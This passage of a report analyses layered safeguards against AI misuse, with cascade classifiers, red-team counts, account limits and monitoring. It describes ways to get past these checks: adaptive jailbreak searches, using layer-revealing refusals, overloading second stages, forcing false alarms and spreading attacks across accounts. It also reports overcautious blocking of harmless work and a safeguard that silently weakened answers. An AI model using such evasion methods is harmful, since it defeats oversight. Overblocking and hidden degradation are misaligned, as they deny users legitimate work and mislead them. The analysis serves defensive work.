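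OpenAI also says that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Without a false positive rate, readers can't tell whether the increase reflects better detection, a lower threshold or both. OpenAI calls the approach deliberately conservative and acknowledges that it causes friction for harmless users.

Four private companies tried to find jailbreaks for Astra with more information than an ordinary attacker would have, including which stage of the stack had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations.

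OpenAI's case for its biology safeguards also relies on action against accounts after a block. OpenAI reasons that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer. Repeated flags can lead to closer review of an account, tighter restrictions or a ban. This gives the stack a second way to stop someone whose first few attempts succeed, but it helps less against a universal jailbreak, which may trigger few flags.

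### Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their research informed the probes now used to detect cybersecurity misuse in public versions of Gemini. They don't say that Google has deployed the two-threshold cascade of theirs described earlier.

In the paper's tests, the cascade's best setting sent about 8% of inputs to its language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. At that setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error, which counts false positives in ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, than the probe or Flash alone. According to the paper, a cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. If all inputs cost the same to judge, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything, so the two figures probably refer to different settings. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cascade's advantage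 in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving in cost is much clearer.

The probe and Flash had different weaknesses, which is what a cascade needs. These were their miss rates on five kinds of harmful request:

| Harmful requests | Probe missed | Gemini 2.5 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Inside very long documents | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Built up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
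| Wrapped in known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by a model as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe also wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. The two were equally accurate on short, direct requests, so testing only those would not have revealed the differences.

In the last row, Google's probe missed twice as many of the rewritten requests as a language model that read the text. This is relevant to Anthropic's argument that probes are hard to fool, but the finding may not apply to Anthropic's probe, because Google's differs in design and subject and judges only the request. The result does show that reading activations does not always protect against disguised requests.

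A cascade catches such misses only if the probe's score is uncertain, because the cascade never sends Flash a request that the probe clears. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

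## What happens to harmless requests that are flagged

How much a false positive affects the user depends on what the service does after the flag. A refused user gets no answer, while a user whose request goes to a second check may notice only a short delay. The service's action also matters for harmful requests that the stack correctly flags, because some actions still give the user an answer.

### What each response costs

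| Response to a flag | Who bears the cost of a false positive | How harm can get through despite the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user, who gets no answer | The user rewords the request until it passes |
| Handover to a weaker model | The user, who may get a worse answer | The weaker model gives a harmful answer |
| Second automatic check | The operator, who pays for computing, and the user, who waits | The second check wrongly clears the request |
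| Human review | The operator, who pays reviewers, and the user, who waits or loses privacy | The reviewer makes a mistake or gets to the case too late |
| Exemption for verified users | Users who must apply, and those who don't qualify | A verified user turns out to be malicious, or someone steals the account |

An operator can flag more requests if its response to a flag does less harm to users whose requests are harmless. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful, refusing a harmless request does damage c, and answering a harmful one does damage L. Refusing is worthwhile if pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(c + L). If c is 1 and L is 1,000, the operator should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

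Handing the request to a weaker model might reduce c to 0.2. But if the weaker model's answer to a harmful request does damage w, the handover prevents only L − w. If w is 100, a handover is better than a normal answer whenever p exceeds about 0.02%, so the operator can flag requests that are much more likely to be harmless. If w is 900, the cutoff rises to 0.2%, because the weaker model's answer does nearly as much damage as the stronger model's.

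### Claude Fable 5's handover to an older model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal.

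Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad, so most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus, including harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar "safety margin" for cybersecurity: the classifiers also flag a band of probably harmless requests, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them reaches only low-risk material.

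Users began complaining almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a June 2026 report in The Register, describes a user whose session triggered the safeguards when the only input was "hello". Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, said Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. These reports show that the classifiers made some absurd mistakes, but not how often. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and had promised to reduce these errors.

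In an early bypass, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same, so handing the requests over to one of them would not have withheld anything. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. The consequences for a provider of missing a harmful request can therefore be far greater than the damage the request does. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

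Later updates made the classifiers intervene less often. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities. Neither percentage measures how many harmful requests the updated classifiers miss.

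The handover rate also leaves out some of the inconvenience. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the classifiers again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so users may not know what caused a flag. For developers who use the model through its programming interface, a flagged request stops unless they have set up a handover. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including biology requests, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

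### How a low average hides a high rate

False positives are rarely spread evenly, because classifiers detect particular subjects and some people regularly work on those subjects. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests, 10,000 of them from biologists, and wrongly flags 500 (0.05%). If all 500 come from biologists, their false positive rate is 5%, a hundred times the average. Even if only half do, the biologists' rate is 2.5%, compared with about 0.025% for everyone else.

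A group's rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by the group's share of traffic, up to 100%. If 5% of sessions are affected overall, that could mean one in 20 sessions for every group, or every session for a profession that accounts for 5% of traffic.

Fable 5's launch was closer to the second case. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw handovers on about 8% of its tasks, mostly scientific ones. Another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The difference between subjects is too large to dismiss, even though test questions aren't ordinary traffic.

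An average can also improve without every group of users benefiting. After the August update, people asking about symptoms or lab results should have seen far fewer handovers, but a virologist may have seen no change, because Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. If the policy covers virology, a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus is not a false positive under that definition when it is flagged. It does count as one in this report's error rates, because the question is harmless. A more accurate classifier would not help this researcher unless Anthropic also changed the policy or could verify who was asking.

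Flagging harmless requests eventually hurts the provider too. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, as saying the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and working to improve.

### A blocked incident investigation

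False positives can do more damage when the user has little time. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code, which the staff had to include. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

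*The safety penalty*, published in August by Cisco's security research group, Talos, uses this case to argue that guardrails slow defenders while attackers choose models without them. Talos says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, though Hugging Face's own account doesn't mention a delay. Talos also says the model refused the work, whereas Hugging Face refers to the providers' guardrails, so it isn't clear whether a classifier or the model's trained refusals caused the problem.

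The argument is strongest where freely available models are about as capable as the guarded ones, which Cisco Talos believes is increasingly the case. If the guarded model is much better at attacks, blocking it still denies attackers help they couldn't get from a free model. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

More accurate text classification would not fully solve the problem, because an investigator and an attacker can submit the same code. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their work and to have an alternative ready. One option is a gateway that detects refusals and sends the request to a less restricted model under the team's control. Unlike Anthropic's handover, which reduces what a flagged user can do, the gateway restores it. The organisation then has to catch any misuse by its own staff, because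 the original provider's safeguards no longer apply.

### Access for verified users

Verification gives a provider information that the text of a request lacks. If the provider knows that a user works for a hospital's security team, the same piece of malware is less likely to be part of an attack. This lowers p in the earlier formula, so flagging the request may no longer be worthwhile.

Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5 to selected users as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Biology researchers in its planned access programme would use the model without its biology and chemistry restrictions, but the cybersecurity restrictions would remain. Those limit the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person, but that person would still have a more capable model with fewer checks in the field where misuse is most dangerous.

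Harmless requests can still go unanswered when people have to apply for access or can't qualify. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it limited access to a set of US organisations, with plans to expand. A student, an independent researcher or a foreign hospital might have equally harmless requests but no way to get the stronger model to answer them. Applications also take time. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warns that an exception process is no substitute for a tested alternative model when an attack is already under way.

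### How many cases people can review

Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier lacks, but their time is limited. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them for review. Reviewing those 5,000 cases at ten minutes each takes about 833 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work per shift, the service needs 139 reviewers on duty every day, or about 195 employees working five days a week, before allowing for holidays and illness.

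Most of this work would be on harmless exchanges because of the base-rate effect. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the classifiers flag 90% of those, the 5,000 cases would include 90 harmful ones. The service would pay for about nine hours of review for each harmful exchange found, and reviewers who see 98 harmless cases in every 100 may start approving cases too quickly.

A review team large enough for an average day can still fall far behind. Suppose 5,000 cases are flagged on a normal day and the team can review 5,500. If a faulty classifier update doubles the number of flags for one day, 4,500 cases are still waiting at the end of that day. The team can clear only 500 extra cases a day, so it needs nine days to catch up.

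Few chatbot users would wait even ten minutes for an answer, so review suits decisions that can be made later, such as whether to suspend an account. In the meantime, the service must either withhold the answer, which effectively turns a false positive into a refusal, or release it. Once the answer is released, review can only prevent further harm, so it's misleading to count every referral for review as a catch.

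Human reviewers can't replace the automatic second stage of a cascade like Anthropic's. If the first stage sent them 5.5% of ten million exchanges a day, they would receive 550,000 cases daily, and the service would need more than 15,000 reviewers on duty. It makes more sense to use automatic checks first, then combine repeated flags from one account into a single case.

Reviewers need records to examine, so data is also kept on users whom the classifiers never flag. Anthropic announced at Fable 5's launch that it would keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. After customers raised objections, including to its data retention, it developed a system in which businesses store their own data and, by default, do any human review themselves. Those businesses then have to pay for the staff, and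 they are reviewing their own use.

### Interventions that users don't see

Another safeguard in Fable 5 originally made answers less effective, without telling the user, if a request appeared to concern the development of advanced language models. A refusal would at least have shown users that something had gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't.

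The affected traffic was also unevenly distributed, coming from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. If those organisations had sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers. Because the intervention was hidden, a researcher who received a weakened answer could have blamed the idea, the prompt or the model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Anthropic apologised and made the intervention visible. These requests now go to an Opus model, with a notice to the user.

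An ordinary test of usefulness can also miss silent interventions. *The Price of Safety* measured the side effects of four defences for an AI agent's memory when nobody was attacking. The agent read five long conversations, stored facts from them, and answered 255 questions. One defence looked for suspicious phrases and another checked where text came from. A third used a language model to judge whether each new message was suspicious. The fourth, called a reranker, used a language model to judge whether to trust each stored memory before the agent used it. The researchers ran every arrangement three times.

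Together, the four defences increased token use by 4.5%, all of it from the two that used a language model. None of them measurably reduced accuracy, alone or combined, although the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Accuracy was 4.7 points higher with all four running than with none, but the researchers don't count this as a benefit, because blocking a single message changed which later facts the agent stored.

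Measuring only accuracy would have missed many false positives. On its own, the reranker dropped only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. With all four defences, 8.0% did. An annotator examined 50 memories dropped by the reranker on its own, with the author deciding four unclear cases, and found that the content justified only two of the drops. Another 26 drops removed information relevant to the question, but only three of those changed the agent's answer from right to wrong. Often the agent didn't need the missing memory.

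The reranker saw each memory without the question or the original message, and could reject the same memory every time the agent retrieved it. The researchers suggest supplying that context but didn't test this. Their result is also a limited test of stacking, because the phrase filter and the source check never blocked anything. In the stack of seven safeguards, where layers changed one another's inputs, combining them caused many extra refusals. An earlier version of the memory study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions.

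## How attackers can use order, exits and refusals

A stack's measured miss rate is an average over a set of test inputs, but an attacker chooses what to send. Suppose 1% of harmful test inputs get past a stack. An attacker who sent 300 similar inputs would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learned from each failure would probably need fewer.

If two accurate layers have a low φ on test data, few of the test inputs get past both. But an attacker who searches for such inputs may still find many, including ones unlike anything in the test. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a filter stopped every prompt from an older attack but none from an adaptive search.

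*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) found a similar gap in escalation cascades that screen requests to websites. The first stages it tested included Jev, the decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch compared with language-model judges. Jev escalated 99% of attacks and about 5% of harmless requests, even though its threshold had been set without any attacks of the same kind. An automated search then got 43% of a sample of these attacks past Jev, using at most 300 queries per attack.

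A different second layer still helped. Only 5% of the requests that got past Jev also got past Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare. But the search had targeted only Jev, so an attacker who targeted both might get more requests through.

### What the first stage clears

New kinds of attack are especially risky for a stack that stops once a stage clears an input, because the first stage may have learned only from older attacks and the second never receives what the first clears. Kisielewicz and colleagues used ModernBERT, a small language model, to detect attempts to access files that a website isn't meant to share. When its training data included such attacks, the model escalated nearly all of them. When the data left them out, it escalated only 50% to 81%, depending on the training run, and rated 37% to 60% as less than 5% likely to be attacks.

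Putting a check that uses even less compute in front can make this worse. Jev on its own escalated 98% of 423 recent exploits. When pattern rules passed only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the combination escalated 73%.

One remedy is a low threshold at the first stage, like the one Anthropic chose for its two-stage cascade. This leaves an attacker less room. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' tests, the search succeeded much more often when the first stage could escalate less harmless traffic:

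| Harmless traffic escalated | Attacks that got past Jev | Attacks that got past Clef |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 26% |
| 1% | 71% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 97% |

Each percentage is a share of the attacks that the model escalated before the search changed them. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the search was limited to 150 queries per attack against Clef.

Moving from the last row to the first sends the second stage 50 times as much harmless traffic. Even then, a low threshold can't help with attacks that get the same first-stage score as harmless requests. The pattern rules gave a score of zero to 80% of the exploits that bypass a login and to most harmless requests, so no threshold could separate the two.

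### Rechecking a random sample

The other remedy is to send a random sample of cleared exchanges to a stronger layer. An attacker can't avoid this by keeping the first stage's score low, because the score doesn't affect which exchanges the service picks.

Suppose a service rechecks 1% of cleared exchanges with a layer that catches 90% of harmful ones. Each harmful exchange that was cleared then has a 0.9% chance of detection. If one account has 300 harmful exchanges cleared, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.991³⁰⁰, or about 93%.

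This assumes that the stronger layer's misses are independent, but one attacker's attempts are often similar. If the layer catches either all of an attacker's attempts or none, the chance of noticing the attacker falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), or about 86%. An attacker who succeeds on the first try and then stops has a 99.1% chance of going unnoticed.

Rechecks can run after the user has received the answer, so they add no delay, but they also can't prevent the first harm. They take little extra compute. In a cascade that already escalates 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's does, rechecking 1% of cleared exchanges would add about 17% to the second stage's work. If that stage wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, a service that clears ten million exchanges a day would have about 100 false alarms a day to investigate.

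### Refusals that reveal the blocking layer

Suppose a stack has two layers and a random attempt gets past each one once in 1,000 tries. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, they have to get past both layers on the same try, which takes about 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, tries on average.

If the refusal shows which layer blocked the attempt, a refusal from the second layer means that the attempt got past the first. The attacker can then keep whatever worked and change only the rest. Each layer takes about 1,000 tries to solve, so two layers take about 2,000. With three such layers, the attacker would need about 3,000 tries, compared with a billion without that information.

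The smaller number applies only if the attacker can get past one layer without undoing what got them past another. This is easier when the layers examine separate things, such as the request and the answer, than when an exchange classifier judges both together.

A service can reveal which layer blocked a request without naming it. Its input and output checks may use different refusal messages, or a refusal may arrive too quickly for the model to have written anything. If an answer stops halfway through, the request must have passed the input check.

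In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that conventional attacks on a stack they built had a 0% success rate on questions about catastrophic harm. An attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time with feedback on which layer had blocked it, and 33% of the time without access to the target. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute.

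The stack was allowed a 15% false positive rate, far more than a real service could accept, which should have made it harder to attack. But its models were probably much smaller than those in commercial systems. The attacker in the second test had no access to the target, so the drop from 71% to 33% doesn't measure the value of the feedback alone.

### Uniform refusals and response times

McKenzie and colleagues recommend giving every refusal the same format and response time, whichever layer caused it. Using one message takes the operator almost no effort, but equalising the times means delaying fast refusals to match slow ones. If 0.05% of requests end in a refusal and the service holds each one for an extra four seconds, the average delay over all traffic rises by only 2 milliseconds, though every wrongly refused user waits four seconds longer.

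Some evidence from a related problem suggests that padding response times can work. *Mirage* (2026) adds delays to stop attackers from learning what is in a language model's cache, its store of reusable computation. Across the range of settings tested, the delays prevented the leak, and only the amount of added delay changed. But equal delays can't hide that an answer stopped halfway through. To hide that, the service would have to hold back every answer until it was complete, which would slow down all traffic.

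Uniform refusals also cause problems for honest developers. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a refusal can include which classifier blocked the request, to help developers choose another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists five policy areas that a refusal can name. For one of them, developers should reword the prompt instead of switching models, which a generic refusal wouldn't make clear. Naming the policy area tells attackers less than revealing a layer's exact position in the stack, but it still gives them feedback. A provider could limit such details to verified customers.

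Even when every refusal is identical, an attacker still learns that an attempt failed. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues show in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack can work using only this signal. They also show that the search triggers many flags, so they recommend monitoring across many requests.

### Filters that attackers can't practise on

If a service uses a publicly available guard model, an attacker can run the same model privately and test any number of inputs without the service flagging them. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the models used as filters strictly separate from those available to the public.

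This rules out the cheapest option for many operators, who would have to train or at least fine-tune their own guard model. It also makes the filter harder for outside researchers to examine, and it doesn't stop attacks that carry over from a similar model, as the 33% result shows. How well attacks carry over depends on the models. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' tests, none of the requests that got past Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, also got past Jev or Clef.

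### Limits on accounts

An operator can close or restrict an account after several flags. If the limit is five flags and nearly every failed attempt triggers one, an attacker needs about 400 accounts to make 2,000 attempts and about 200,000 accounts to make a million. Account limits work much better when refusals don't reveal which layer blocked the request, because the attacker then needs many more attempts.

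Some attackers can get hundreds of accounts easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. Strict limits can also hurt honest users who work in the subjects that classifiers flag most. A biologist whose harmless requests are flagged 5% of the time would reach five flags after about 100 requests.

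Monitoring several accounts together can help detect attacks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model examines its requests together. The monitor caught cyberattacks spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation separately, and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts. But its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the simulated traffic contained far more attacks than a real service would receive.

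Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied what a provider can learn when payment and network records don't link the accounts. The best-calibrated monitors caught simple copying campaigns in most weeks, but the attackers controlled at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. Khilar found no usable detector when they controlled 2.5% or less, and a campaign of fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Honest groups, such as a company testing a model from ten accounts, can also look the same as attackers. The method was much more promising as a follow-up to other evidence. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could find nearly all the others, although that test used thresholds and a campaign size that a real provider wouldn't know.

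### Retraining on new attacks

Attackers have unlimited time to study a classifier that never changes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and found that it became less accurate over the next nine. Regular retraining helped it stay accurate, even when the detector labeled the new data itself. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. If a detector confidently labels a completely new attack as harmless, retraining on that label would reinforce the mistake.

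*Rapid Response* (2024) tests whether a defence can learn from a few examples of a new attack and then stop unseen variations of it. It assumes that the provider can recognise successful attacks afterwards. Random rechecks are one way to find them, but if every available layer misses an attack, the provider won't be able to add it to the new training data.

Retraining can cause false positives too. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT on exploits from 2015 to 2024 and tested it on newer ones. It escalated 99% of the newer exploits, but also 89% of harmless requests in the same format. When the training data didn't include the older exploits, it escalated 2% of those harmless requests. ModernBERT had largely learned to recognise the format of the exploit requests, so the operator would have discovered the problem only by testing harmless requests that resembled attacks.

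These defences can make attacks much slower without making them impossible. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but testers eventually jailbroke every system.

### Forcing false alarms

Some attackers want a stack to block harmless requests. A competitor might do this to make a service unreliable. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can use false positives in text safeguards to deny service to legitimate users. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, did the same with images. They altered harmless pictures too slightly for people to notice, and four guard models rejected 78% to 84% of ordinary requests that included them. This could affect anyone who found such a picture online and used it in a request. The attack required access to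 the guard model's weights, which is another reason to keep filters private.

A veto stack refuses a request if any layer flags it, so it resists forced refusals no better than its most easily triggered layer. If an attacker can alter harmless requests so that three layers wrongly flag them 1%, 5% and 80% of the time, the stack will wrongly refuse at least 80% of them. Adding another veto layer can't lower that figure and may raise it.

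A confirm rule offers more protection because the attacker has to trigger both stages, but the same harmless input may trigger both. Kisielewicz and colleagues collected harmless requests that resembled attacks. Clef escalated 8% of them overall, but 49% of those that Jev escalated. A privately trained detector showed no such consistent increase.

If every flag counts towards a ban, an attacker could also get an honest user's account closed by forcing false alarms with a few altered pictures. The operator should therefore have a more reliable check, or a person, examine the flagged requests before closing an account.

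### Overloading the second stage

The second stage of an escalation cascade usually has capacity for only a small share of traffic, so an attacker can overload it with harmless requests that the first stage tends to escalate. The number of requests needed is the second stage's capacity divided by the share escalated. With a capacity of ten requests per second and Clef as the first stage, Kisielewicz and colleagues' measurements give:

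| Harmless requests sent | Share escalated | Requests per second to fill the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 200 |
| Resembling attacks | 8.2% | 122 |
| Altered to trigger escalation | 97% | About 10 |

A simple filter could have stopped the altered requests, but it would also have refused 7% of the genuine requests in the recorded traffic.

An attacker can also slow down each check. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which guardrails that write out their reasoning took up to 148 times as long as usual. A fixed limit on reasoning length prevents this, but the operator then has to decide what to do when a guardrail reaches the limit without a verdict.

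A system can defend against floods by limiting how many escalations each account can cause and reserving some capacity for known customers. This protects those customers, but an attacker with many accounts can still overwhelm the capacity left for everyone else. Limiting the total number of escalations from unknown users prevents this, but it also causes the system to reject many legitimate ones. In one test that Gu and colleagues describe, such a limit cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. The share of unknown users' legitimate escalations that the system rejected rose from 2.8% to 52.1%.

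If a service lets waiting requests through when its second stage is full, an attacker can flood that stage and then send a harmful request that would normally be blocked. For serious harms, the service should therefore withhold the answer until the check is complete. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) applies this rule to scanners for agent skills, treating an incomplete check as a reason to withhold the skill. Similarly, if Anthropic's fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic lets the original refusal stand.

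Refusing every escalated query during an overload stops harmful requests from getting through but gives an attacker a way to deny service. Anthropic's system would normally refuse only about one in 110 of these queries, so its refusal rate for them would rise about 110-fold. The service could reduce the damage by briefly queueing escalated queries or sending them to a weaker model, as long as that model's answers would do much less harm.

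The first stage can fail too. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system for detecting attacks and faults in water networks, sends a case for review whenever the first-stage check fails, rather than assuming it is harmless. That is safe for occasional failures. But if the first stage of a cascade that normally escalates 5.5% of traffic stopped working altogether, the second stage would receive about 18 times its usual load. The operator would then have to refuse most requests or suspend the service until the first stage recovered.

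## How much a test of a stack can show

A good stack lets few harmful inputs past all its layers, so a test will find few joint misses. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful inputs, the joint miss rate is 0.01% when their misses are independent and 0.11% when the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.1. A test with 1,000 harmful inputs would find no joint misses about 90% of the time if the misses are independent and 34% of the time if φ is 0.1, so finding none is only weak evidence of independence. With 10,000 inputs, the expected counts are 1 and 11, which are much easier to distinguish.

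Multiplying miss rates is appealing partly because a thousand inputs are enough to roughly estimate each layer's rate. The product then looks like a measurement of a combined miss rate far lower than the test could have detected.

### When nothing gets through

If a stack misses a share p of harmful inputs, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent harmful test inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no misses can therefore put the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

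To support a claim that a stack misses at most 0.1% of harmful inputs, a tester needs to run 3,000 harmful inputs without a miss. With one miss, the tester needs about 4,700 inputs, and with two, about 6,300. Supporting a claim of at most 0.01% takes 30,000 inputs without a miss.

Tests of stacks are often much smaller. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, no attack got past the full stack on Llama-2 in 300 attempts, which gives an upper limit of 1% on the success rate. But the experiment made three attempts at each of 100 behaviours. If the three attempts always had the same result, it would amount to 100 trials, and the limit would be 3%. Yang's pattern rules and four judges together missed 2 of 560 dangerous actions, or 0.36%, with a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 1.3%. These limits apply only to inputs like those tested.

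### Anthropic's red-team counts

Similar arithmetic works when a test finds a few failures. The number of rare, independent events in a long series approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. An exact 95% interval leaves out any expected number so low that a count at least as high as the one observed would have less than a 2.5% chance, and any so high that a count at least as low would. For 13 events, the interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2. Applying this to the counts in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for Anthropic's four systems gives:

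| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The first and last intervals overlap for most of their length, but this doesn't prove that the two rates are equal, so a direct comparison is better. The production version received 22% of the queries sent to these two systems. If both had the same true rate, the production version would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The counts are compatible with a production rate anywhere from less than 1% of the original pair's to 1.8 times as high.

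Pooling the three later systems gives somewhat stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems had the same rate, the original pair would have had 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities about 4.5% of the time. So the later designs were probably harder to break than the original pair, but these counts aren't enough to rank the later designs. With only one vulnerability found, the production version would have needed about 560,000 queries to bring its upper limit below the original pair's lower limit.

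### Queries, people and hours

These intervals are too narrow because the queries weren't independent. An attacker learns from one refusal what to try next, and a skilled attacker may find several vulnerabilities while a hundred others find none. If 100 people each send 2,000 queries and nobody succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0015% on the success rate per query, but up to 3% of similar attackers might still succeed. If 1,000 such people later attacked the service, the operator should be prepared for as many as 30 of them to succeed.

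The number of queries also depends on who counts as an attacker. Anthropic included only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to exclude people who had joined for free access to the model. This filter is sensible, but it depends on the system being tested, so the same person might count as an attacker against a strict classifier but not against a lenient one.

Queries also weren't equivalent across campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The first two changes probably made each query more dangerous. If so, the falling rates understate the improvement. The cut in smaller rewards may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

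Discovery time reflects the effort an attack takes a person more closely than a count of queries does. The production version did best by this measure, with a minimum time of 30 hours, the longest of the four systems. But a minimum depends heavily on how many people are looking. If one person needs 1,000 hours on average, and success is equally likely in every hour, the first of 10 people will succeed after an average of 100 hours, and the first of 100 after an average of 10 hours. Averaging the times of successful attacks also leaves out everyone who gave up.

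Dividing the number of vulnerabilities by the total hours everyone spent avoids both problems. For the production version, one vulnerability in 1,736 hours gives a 95% interval from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. This rate is as imprecise as the rate per query because both are based on a single discovery.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) takes fuller account of the time testers spend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In this example, testers receive a list of harmful requests, and a curve for each tester shows how many they have got answered after a given number of hours. A tester who never succeeds is still included, with a curve that stays at zero.

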